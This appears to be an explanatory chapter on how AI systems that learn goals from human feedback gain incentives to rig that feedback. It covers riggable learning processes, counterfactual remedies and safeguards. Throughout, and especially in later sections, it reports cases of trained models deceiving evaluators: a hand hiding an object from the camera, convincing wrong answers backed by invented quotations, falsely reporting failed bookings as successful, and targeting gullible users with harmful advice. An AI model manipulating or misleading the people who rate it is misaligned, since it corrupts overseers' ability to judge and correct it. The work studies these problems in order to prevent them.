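The household robot that asked "You'd like it nice and quiet, wouldn't you?" gained nothing from hearing "quiet". It only misread the answer. Suppose now that the designers have told the robot to treat the owner's answer as its goal, so it earns one point for taking a quiet route if the owner answers "quiet", or a route that avoids the rug if the owner answers "noisy". The way around the rug is long, and the robot loses 0.4 points for driving it. It can therefore earn 1 point after "quiet" but only 0.6 after "noisy".

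With the probabilities from the previous section, the neutral question gets the answer "quiet" 50% of the time and the leading question gets it 74% of the time. The robot asks the leading question because, by its own count, the expected score is 0.90 points, against 0.80 for the neutral one. Measured by what the owner actually wants, the leading question is worse, with an expected 0.58 points against 0.62. The robot therefore has an incentive for the kind of manipulation that Armstrong illustrated with cake and death.

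### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Designers could avoid this by asking all the questions before training and then freezing the reward function, so the system has no answers left to influence. But Christiano and colleagues got better results by spreading questions throughout training. Later feedback also lets people correct the reward when the system finds an unwanted way to score well.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Such a system's actions can change the feedback a person gives it. They mention an algorithm with an incentive to give a user a secret password while supposedly asking for it, because the algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the correct password.

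In their model, the system follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. Each run produces a history $h$, the complete record of what the system did and observed. A *learning process* assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after each complete history. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

The system scores the whole run by the reward functions it ends up with. Its actions can raise this score by improving $R(h)$, how well the run satisfies a given reward function, or by changing $P(R \mid h)$, the probability it assigns to each reward function after the run.

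Because the final reward function applies to the whole run, a system can act first and then steer the choice of reward function to favor what it did. In an earlier post, *Reward function learning* (2018), Armstrong describes a robot that can either cook or wash, with levers that set which one is its goal. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, then go to the levers and select cooking, which produces no food but makes the pizzas count toward its reward. The household robot could likewise drive over the rug first and then ask its owner the leading question.

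### A child asks a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives 1, because $R_B$ is easier to satisfy. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts the answer as the goal. Whether this rule counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

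Suppose the parents agree with each other, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Asking either parent reveals which kind of family the child lives in. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there has to be a rule $P(R \mid \mu)$, which assigns reward functions to possible worlds $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

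The system's actions do not appear in $P(R \mid \mu)$. The right reward function depends only on the world $\mu$, and the history only provides evidence about which world the system is in.

Now suppose each parent's answer is independent of the other's, with even odds of "banker" and "doctor". The child can't push the result towards banking, because both parents offer the same odds. The process is *unriggable*, meaning that the average reward function the system will end up with,

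$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the run. Here the average is half $R_B$ and half $R_D$, whichever parent the child asks.

The world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor" shows that the process is still influenceable. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of $R_B$. This world is still possible at that point, so the rule would have to assign it $R_B$. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the rule would have to assign it $R_D$ for the same reason. The rule can't assign both, so no fact about this world settles the child's proper career until the child chooses whom to ask.

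Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The average reward function is now $R_B$ after asking the mother and $R_D$ after asking the father, so the process is *riggable*. The child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother because banking gives a reward of 10.

| What the child believes | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Learning process |
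|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds of either answer | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, with even odds for each | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The child follows the same rule in every row, so designers can't tell whether a process is riggable from the rule alone. They also have to know what the system might find out. Suppose that, in the middle row, the child overhears the father praising medicine and becomes sure that he will say "doctor". Asking him now leads to a reward of 1, while asking the mother has an expected reward of 5.5. Armstrong made the same point in *Reward function learning* with a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant, who answers at random.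 If the robot knew in advance what the adult would say, it could rig the process by choosing whom to ask.

The household robot's rule of adopting the owner's answer is also riggable, because the leading question moves the average goal from an even split to 74% quiet.

### Playing chess to lose

An unriggable process can still let a system reverse its goal. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether the system plays white or black, and the system normally earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins.

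Because the coin is fair, the system has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, whether or not it swaps the rewards. The average reward function is the same either way, so the process is unriggable. But against an equally good opponent who is trying to win, the system can win at most about half the games, whereas it can lose on purpose almost every time, so it swaps the rewards and loses deliberately.

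The test for riggability misses the swap because it averages over the coin toss, and the swap changes only which reward function goes with which side. The definition of uninfluenceable does catch it, since heads leads to one reward function without the swap and to the other with it.

### What the theorems add

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A system that updates by Bayes' rule may learn from a question, but it can't expect the answer to raise the probability of any particular world. Because these probabilities stay the same on average, the average reward function does too.

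Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes give every policy the same value, so they have the same best policies.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the replacement can use odd reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, the replacement assigns the following:

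- If both parents would say "banker", the reward is $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$.
- If both would say "doctor", it is $1.5R_D - 0.5R_B$.
- If they disagree, it is $0.5R_B + 0.5R_D$.

After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer, so the average of $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ and $0.5R_B + 0.5R_D$ is $R_B$. The sums match the original process, but the first reward function takes away points for success in medicine, which neither parent wanted. The theorem also covers the chess example, so some uninfluenceable process gives a system the same reason to lose its games on purpose.

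Armstrong had already warned in *Reward function learning* that being uninfluenceable does not make a learning process good. "Ask the infant" is uninfluenceable, and so is a process that learns what the adult wants and does the opposite, or one that never learns anything. Uninfluenceability prevents the system from steering the process, but the designers still have to choose the right fact for it to learn.

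Riggable processes can also lead an agent to *sacrifice reward with certainty*, which Armstrong and colleagues define as following a policy when another is guaranteed to do better under every reward function that the process could produce. Suppose that asking the mother, who will say "banker", also reduces the child's reward by one point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking her loses a point under both reward functions, so whichever career is right, the child gives up that point only to get a more convenient goal.

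The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if, under some *relabelling*, its best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

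A riggable process may therefore behave well with a particular set of reward functions. If the banker and doctor rewards were equally easy to earn, the child would have no reason to pay the mother. But designers use reward learning because they don't know the right reward function in advance, so they can't count on it giving the system no reason to rig the process.

### Pointless questions and questions avoided

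Armstrong and colleagues modeled the family in a small grid world. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the goal stated by the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it treats both goals as equally likely.

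They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They trained both agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the reward each action leads to, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. The true rewards in the table count the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best plan | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
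|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always "banker", father always "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | Ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same from both, with even odds | Ask the father, then act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the mother's answer never varies, so visiting her provides no information. The standard agent still makes the trip, because the banker reward counts in full only once her answer is in its history. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves 0.4 points. The counterfactual agent's plan is better under both reward functions, so the standard agent is certain to lose reward by making the trip.

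When both parents always say "doctor", the standard agent expects more reward if it doesn't ask. Until it hears an answer, it counts half of the banker reward, so the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. An answer would leave it with only the doctor reward of 1 to pursue. It therefore takes the money, which earns nothing under the true reward, and loses 0.1 for the turn.

When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It gets 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then the agent only loses 0.3 points for the trip, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and gets 5.0. This comparison treats the mother as the authority; if the father's answer were the correct one, the standard agent's 5.2 would be right. The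 result of −0.1 doesn't depend on that choice, since both parents say "doctor".

A commenter on *Reward function learning* thought that rigging would be a big problem only if the system models how its actions affect people's feedback, and proposed an architecture that separates learning about values from acting. The grid-world runs suggest that a system doesn't need such a model. The agent learned to stop asking through Q-learning, which only records how well actions have scored and doesn't predict what a parent will say. Some systems outside grid worlds have also learned through training to influence the people who rate them.

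### Learning what the owner would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual remedy with an envelope. If people tell a system to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the system can't influence what is inside. If the instruction refers to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the system can write its own. The remedy is to refer to the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would otherwise have written.

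This works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward function in each world by what the process would have concluded under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

The reward function depends only on the world and on a default the designers have already fixed. The policy the system follows does not appear on the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable.

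For the household robot, the default could be to ask the neutral question once and then wait. The robot's goal becomes whatever the owner would have answered to that question. If it asks the leading question instead, the owner's reply is only evidence of what that answer would have been, and weaker evidence than a reply to the neutral question. If the robot can already predict the neutral answer, it doesn't need to ask.

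The designers have to choose a good default policy in advance. If the default is to ask the infant, the system will pursue what the infant would have said. For the household robot, somebody has to decide which wording is neutral, and as in the previous section, collecting more answers can't settle that. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest training the default policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, but less so than a human, so that it has little ability to manipulate anyone.

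The designers must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply. Without a good definition, the robot might count playing a recording of the owner's voice as asking the owner. Armstrong and colleagues connect this difficulty to the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie symbols to the things they stand for, and do not try to solve it.

The system also needs an accurate model of events that never happen. Everitt and Hutter argue that it can learn one if the process that produces people's feedback works the same way under both policies. But they warn that a counterfactual system may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default. Suppose the owner sees the robot cross the rug with muddy wheels and tells it to stop. Under the default, the robot would have waited after its question, leaving the rug clean and the owner with nothing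 to complain about. The complaint then matters only if it changes the robot's estimate of the answer to the neutral question.

Armstrong and colleagues also make a process unriggable by purely algebraic means, adding a correction that cancels any shift in the average goal. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father instead, the correction adds $R_B - R_D$ to his answer of $R_D$, and the child ends up with $R_B$ anyway. This removes the reason to choose between parents. But the corrected rewards can again be combinations like $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, and the process may still be influenceable, as in the chess example.

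### Asking for information and asking for advantage

Everitt and Hutter identify such incentives by drawing *causal influence diagrams*. These show the system's actions, the states of the world, people's feedback and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into an action mean something different: they show what the system knows when it chooses. Everitt and Hutter then check how the person's answer is connected to the reward. In ordinary reward learning, one path runs

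$$\text{action} \to \text{answer} \to \text{reward}$$

because the answer changes the reward function that scores the outcome. The system can gain from this path without doing anything useful with the answer. Everitt and Hutter call this an incentive for *control*, and count it as an incentive to tamper when the system is able to act on it. A system that wants only information has a different path:

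$$\text{answer} \to \text{later action} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{reward}$$

On this path, the answer affects the reward only by helping the system choose what to do next. If every path from the answer to the reward passes through one of the system's later actions, the system's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative.

Everitt and Hutter give an example in which a user wants diamonds and an expert has already told the system so. The system can also ask a fool, who always says "rocks". It has two actions left, and earns a point whenever what it gathers matches the latest feedback. Attempts to gather a diamond succeed 25% of the time, and attempts to gather a rock always succeed. Trying twice for diamonds has an expected reward of 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock guarantees a reward of 1, so an ordinary system asks the fool.

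They describe three designs under which the system would expect no reward from this plan. An uninfluenceable design bases the reward on the user's preferences and treats answers as evidence about them, so a system that knows the fool will say "rocks" whatever the truth is learns nothing from his answer. A counterfactual design also works if the default policy never visits the fool.

Their remaining design scores plans by the current reward function and ignores future updates when planning. Such a system has no incentive to change or prevent the feedback. But it also gives no weight to what it might learn by asking a question, so the designers would have to decide when it asks if they wanted to use it for active querying.

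An incentive to gather information can also be harmful. Everitt and Hutter mention a system that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. The household robot might wake its owner at three in the morning to ask a useful, neutral question. The penalty for the owner's time in the value-of-information formula would discourage this only if the designers set it high enough.

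### Information gain with the wrong answer model

Information gain and the value of information may give a system a motive to manipulate people, even though they seem safe by this standard because they reward learning. A commenter on *Reward function learning* proposed asking people to label the cases with the highest value of information, which would help them sort out their preferences "without being particularly manipulative". Armstrong replied that some series of questions might lead people to conclude that they want the system to lobotomise them and keep them drugged and happy. That conclusion would be very useful to a system looking for an easy goal, so the system would have a motive to find those questions.

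The commenter answered that a question has little value if the system already knows the reply. If the system really is unsure whether people want this, it ought to ask, and if it is wrongly confident that they do, the damage has happened before the question. The commenter also pointed out that a system with consistent beliefs can't expect any sequence of questions to raise the probability of a particular conclusion on average. Everitt and Hutter write this condition as

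$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(R \mid \text{answers}) \mid \pi\bigr] = P(R)$$

Armstrong recognised it as his own definition of "unriggable". He was worried about systems that don't meet it because their designers treat a person's answer as an endorsement instead of as evidence.

Suppose, for example, that the household robot's answer model correctly allows for the leading question. The answer "quiet" then raises the probability of hypothesis A, that the owner cares only about quiet, from 0.40 to 0.51, and "noisy" lowers it to 0.08. The owner answers "quiet" 74% of the time, so the probability of A after the answer still averages 0.40. The robot therefore can't expect to gain by pushing its owner towards A.

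If the answer model ignores the wording, as Bradley-Terry does, "quiet" raises the probability of A to 0.72. The person still gives that answer 74% of the time, so by asking the leading question the robot can raise the expected probability of A by 15 points, to 0.74 × 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.08 = 0.55. A robot that relied on this answer model for everything would not notice the opportunity. But if the designers train its behaviour by trial and error against a reward model that ignores wording, the robot can still learn to ask the leading question.

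So the commenter's defence holds if the answer model is right about the effects of every question the system might ask. Everitt and Hutter attach the same condition to their uninfluenceable design. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, data alone can't determine the answer model, so the designers have to supply it. Everitt and Hutter say the usual assumption that people are noisily rational, which also underlies Bradley-Terry, doesn't describe answers the system has tampered with. If the model assumes the fool is as reliable as the expert, the system may ask both and average their answers.

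### Preferences that the question creates

Even if a system models people's answers perfectly, an answer is evidence of a preference only if that preference exists. Armstrong told the commenter that no fact about the universe simply corresponds to "our preferences". When a system asks about them, he wrote, it learns about the person, and the person both learns about themselves and constructs new preferences. He thinks that these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that constructing new preferences is essential because existing ones are messy and contradictory. This also makes manipulation possible, since he knows of no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want.

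The commenter replied that the system doesn't need to forecast such changes. It can act on its best current guess, learned from labelled examples, and stay open to whatever people decide later. The commenter compared this to Netflix, which can't base recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless its algorithm uses the rental data. Learning only from the labelled data keeps other influences from reaching the learned values directly, but it doesn't protect the labels, because the system's questions may have changed the minds of the people who provide them.

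Under the formal definition, an owner who has never thought about the rug resembles the family whose parents disagree. The neutral question would produce one preference and the leading question another, and before either is asked there may be no fact about which is right. Under the counterfactual remedy, the neutral answer is right by definition. That makes the learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers, not the owner, choose the neutral question as the standard.

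### Keeping the ability to correct the system

Fixing the question in advance also limits the chance to correct earlier mistakes, which was the main attraction of asking people during training. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while the system is running, it "will almost certainly be riggable". The system's actions affect what people see, and therefore what they change. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal before they switch the system on.

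Everitt and Hutter propose combining parts of both. The system uses an uninfluenceable process to learn its reward, but when it plans, it ignores the possibility that people will alter that process, so it has no reason to resist or encourage an alteration. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, but they first have to notice the problem.

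In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the system can influence every form of feedback it receives. Their method trains the system on people's approval and decouples how it collects that feedback. They report that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corrupted feedback, both during training and at its end, and that the method works in complex 3D environments.

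Armstrong also writes, in *Reward function learning*, that a little rigging may be worth accepting in exchange for other good qualities. He says that nearly anything involving human feedback is riggable, and that researchers should work on measuring and controlling the rigging. For the household robot, one measure is how far a wording moves the share of "quiet" answers from the share the neutral question gets. The leading question moves it by 24 percentage points, and the designers could forbid any wording that moves it by more than, say, five. To enforce the limit, they would have to test each wording on owners before the robot could use it, and keep the robot from inventing new ones.

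## What trained systems have done to the people who judge them

Limiting leading questions addresses only one way a robot can affect its owner's answers. Suppose the household robot crosses the rug behind the sofa, and the owner, who can't see it there, praises the route. The robot has misled the owner about what happened. An owner who did see the crossing might still praise it because the robot was charming about it, in which case the robot has swayed the owner's judgement. Or the owner might hear so much about noise that they stop caring about the rug, which is a change in values. A reward learner gets the same praise in each case. Experiments have shown systems misleading real people and swaying simulated ones, but the work on changed values is mostly theoretical.

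### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post about Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Training made whatever people approved of more likely, and from that angle a hand in front of the object earned the same approval as a grasp, so the robot could learn this without any concept of a camera or a viewer.

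Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the person thought they saw. Let $f_i(\tau)$ be the amount of feature $i$ in behaviour $\tau$, $b_i(o)$ the amount the person believes is there after observing $o$, and $w_i$ how much they value it. The real value of the behaviour and the person's feedback are then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(o) = \sum_i w_i\, b_i(o)$$

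An ordinary reward learner assumes that $b_i$ and $f_i$ are the same, so it infers that people like hands in front of balls. If the learner instead accounts for the fact that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it correctly infers that people like grasping.

Knowing the person's beliefs may still not be enough. If the sofa hides the rug in every clip and the owner always assumes the robot went around it, the rug adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison, so its weight cancels out. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover the possible combinations of features. This gives an active learner a reason to choose clips in which the rug is visible.

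They accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person thinks in. They suggest using a large pretrained model to supply a set of features rich enough to express whatever the person believes and values. The work is theoretical, and they did not test it on evaluators.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's output before and after the model was trained on human feedback. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the judges as well as the model.

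The researchers trained the passage model against a reward model that imitated people's judgements on this kind of task, and separately against one trained on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

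| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The judges were still making an effort, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. Before training, the model's false arguments were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. After training, they were consistent and backed by invented quotations and statistics. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

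Wen and colleagues call this unintended because they used standard training and never asked the model to deceive. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after finding problems in the code, which they had wanted to build on. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions for them and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passage. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer and got no extra reward when it did, and all it could learn was to sound right. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

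Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They had treated such a fall as the sign that a model was gaming its reward. Changing the model and the prompt was apparently enough to remove the original result, even with most of the text missing. This does not fit well with their summary, which blames that result entirely on the missing text.

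They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. The code had also shortened about 30% of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team say that many companies also train on shortened text, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people too busy to check a long document. Wen's team stand by the word "unintended" but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

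It seems fair to accept the human measurements but doubt how far they generalise. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models. It is better evidence of what happens when a system is trained on judgements that nobody could have based on the facts, such as an owner's comparisons of clips in which the rug is out of view.

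### Training on approval

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase on the baseline. In a benchmark set in a marketplace, the same training substantially increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). Unlike paltering, empty rhetoric can win approval without changing what people believe about the facts.

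A small bias in raters can become a large one in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data biases the learned reward and that bias changes the model's behaviour. Suppose raters who see two otherwise equal answers pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ to the reward. Training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 98% of the time.

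*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when ratings come from users instead of paid raters. The researchers took a language model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. These users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or opinions on politics, and the researchers set them up so that some harmful replies would please them.

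Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful plans, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers then changed the emotional-support setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give those users harmful replies and nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Critics pointed out that the 2% were labeled gullible in their descriptions, so the model hardly had to find them. Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, called this a poor design choice but said that follow-up experiments without the label gave similar results. A language model playing a gullible user also may not behave like a real one. Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority of real users might give ratings like these.

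Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure its developers. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model that had learned to target the 2%.

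Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters are harder to manipulate, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular rater and can exploit only weaknesses that most people share. A household robot, by contrast, questions the same owner for months, and active querying is meant to build a detailed picture of that person.

### When the person's values change

An owner who has been misled can discover the mistake, and an owner who has been flattered can think again. If the robot has changed what the owner wants, the owner may see nothing to correct. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal model. The standard model of a decision problem has states, actions, and one fixed reward function. Theirs adds the person's state of mind $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function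 $R_\theta$. An action can change both the world and the person:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

If one way of behaving is best under every set of values $\theta$ the person could come to hold, the system can behave that way. Otherwise, designers have to decide whether to use the person's current values, their later values, or the values they would have had without the system.

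Suppose the household robot's owner cares only about the rug. The detour around it still loses the robot 0.4 points, so each trip earns 0.6. The robot could instead cross the rug once while complaining about how noisy the detour is. That trip earns nothing, but the owner now cares only about quiet, so every later trip over the rug earns 1. If the robot scores each trip by what the owner wants at the time, persuasion gives the higher total from the third trip on, with 2.0 points after three trips compared with 1.8 for the detour.

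If the robot scores everything by what the owner wants at the end, it gains immediately from persuading the owner, because the owner then approves of the first crossing too. Using what the owner wanted at the start instead would lead it to leave the owner's views alone, but it would also keep taking the noisy detour after the owner has a baby and asks for quiet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules:

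| Rule | Whose values score the behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to change them early |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The person can't grow out of them |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person improve on them |
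| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | The system is less capable and may still use tricks that work at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Somebody has to know which set is right |
| Unanimous | Every set the person could come to hold must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

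Even a system that sticks to a person's original values can hurt them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that acts on his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but a system that ignores the future will still use clickbait, because the clicks come immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

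Carroll and colleagues argue that familiar methods already apply some of these rules, though nobody chose them. Recommender systems that count clicks resemble the real-time rule. Standard RLHF resembles the final rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any persuasion has already taken effect. The counterfactual remedy is closest to the natural shifts rule.

This argument is about incentives and includes no measurements of people's values. The experiments on misled and swayed judges don't supply them either, because Wen's judges reported whether answers were correct and Williams's users were programs. Li and colleagues did check whether GPT-4's interviews had shifted people's preferences, but neither answer would have earned GPT-4 any reward.

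### Did the system choose the question?

Most of this evidence is about feedback in general rather than active querying in particular. Wen's team drew the questions from existing datasets, and Williams's users started the conversations themselves. The robot hand was trained with a method that can pick clips by disagreement, but the hand's movement fooled people regardless of which clips they saw.

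The booking task comes closer. One of the nudges the model learned was "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The model produced the question itself, and training reinforced it because it led to better ratings. The question is much like the robot's "You'd like it nice and quiet, wouldn't you?", except that the model wasn't asking to learn the user's goals, and the user was simulated. Carroll has also suggested that a model could ask a question to find out whether someone is easy to manipulate and then decide how to treat them, though he said this needed more experiments.

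Armstrong and colleagues' grid-world agent learned to ask whichever parent would give the more rewarding answer. But the parents were a few lines of code, and neither Wen's nor Williams's experiment tests whether an active learner would do the same with real people.

### Safeguards

Designers can separate the program that asks from the program that acts. If the asking program's reward doesn't depend on the owner's answer, it has no incentive to favour "quiet". The support for this comes mainly from analysis of incentives, along with Uesato and colleagues' experiments on decoupling how a system collects approval. Separating the programs still leaves the acting program free to influence the owner between questions, for example by making the detour as noisy as possible. Williams's critics make the related suggestion that the user and the rater should be different people. This would stop a model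 from tailoring its behaviour to the person who rates it, but Wen's judges were independent of the model's users and still accepted more wrong answers.

Fixing the wording in advance, or choosing it at random, takes that choice away from the system. If a coin toss decides between the robot's neutral question, which gets "quiet" from 50% of owners, and its leading one, which gets it from 74%, the average is 62% and the robot can't change it. That is still 12 points higher than with the neutral question alone, and a fixed wording can also bias the answers, as it did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment. Randomising at least lets designers measure the gap between wordings.

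Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and reversing questions to check for consistency. These checks catch unstable answers but are less useful against a convincing falsehood, because someone who believes an invented quotation today will probably believe it next week. They can be more revealing when designers use them on the system. If a model answers "B" to nearly everything, swapping the two options will produce contradictory answers, so this simple test would have exposed the fault that Chandna and colleagues found.

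The best direct evidence supports letting judges see more. OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made the hand's position easier to judge. In the rerun of Wen's experiment, restoring the full passage raised accuracy from near chance to 72%, although both the model and its judge received the text. More access is not always enough. Wen's programmers could read and run all the code, but training the model still raised the share of wrong programs they accepted from 30% to 48%. They had 10 minutes, and the code had become harder to follow.

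### Can anyone define manipulation?

Forbidding manipulation outright would be simpler, if designers could define it. Armstrong once expected that they could do so without first specifying human values, but in *How much can value learning be disentangled* he says he has changed his mind. Whether a remark informs an owner or manipulates them seems to depend on what the owner should have considered. Telling them about the baby next door and asking the leading question both draw their attention to noise.

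Carroll and colleagues' model gives this objection some support. They define influence without mentioning values. A system influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Under this definition, teaching someone to read counts as influence, and so does turning them into a conspiracy theorist. The researchers also show that the same set of states, actions and rewards can look sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it, so the mathematics alone doesn't settle which it is.

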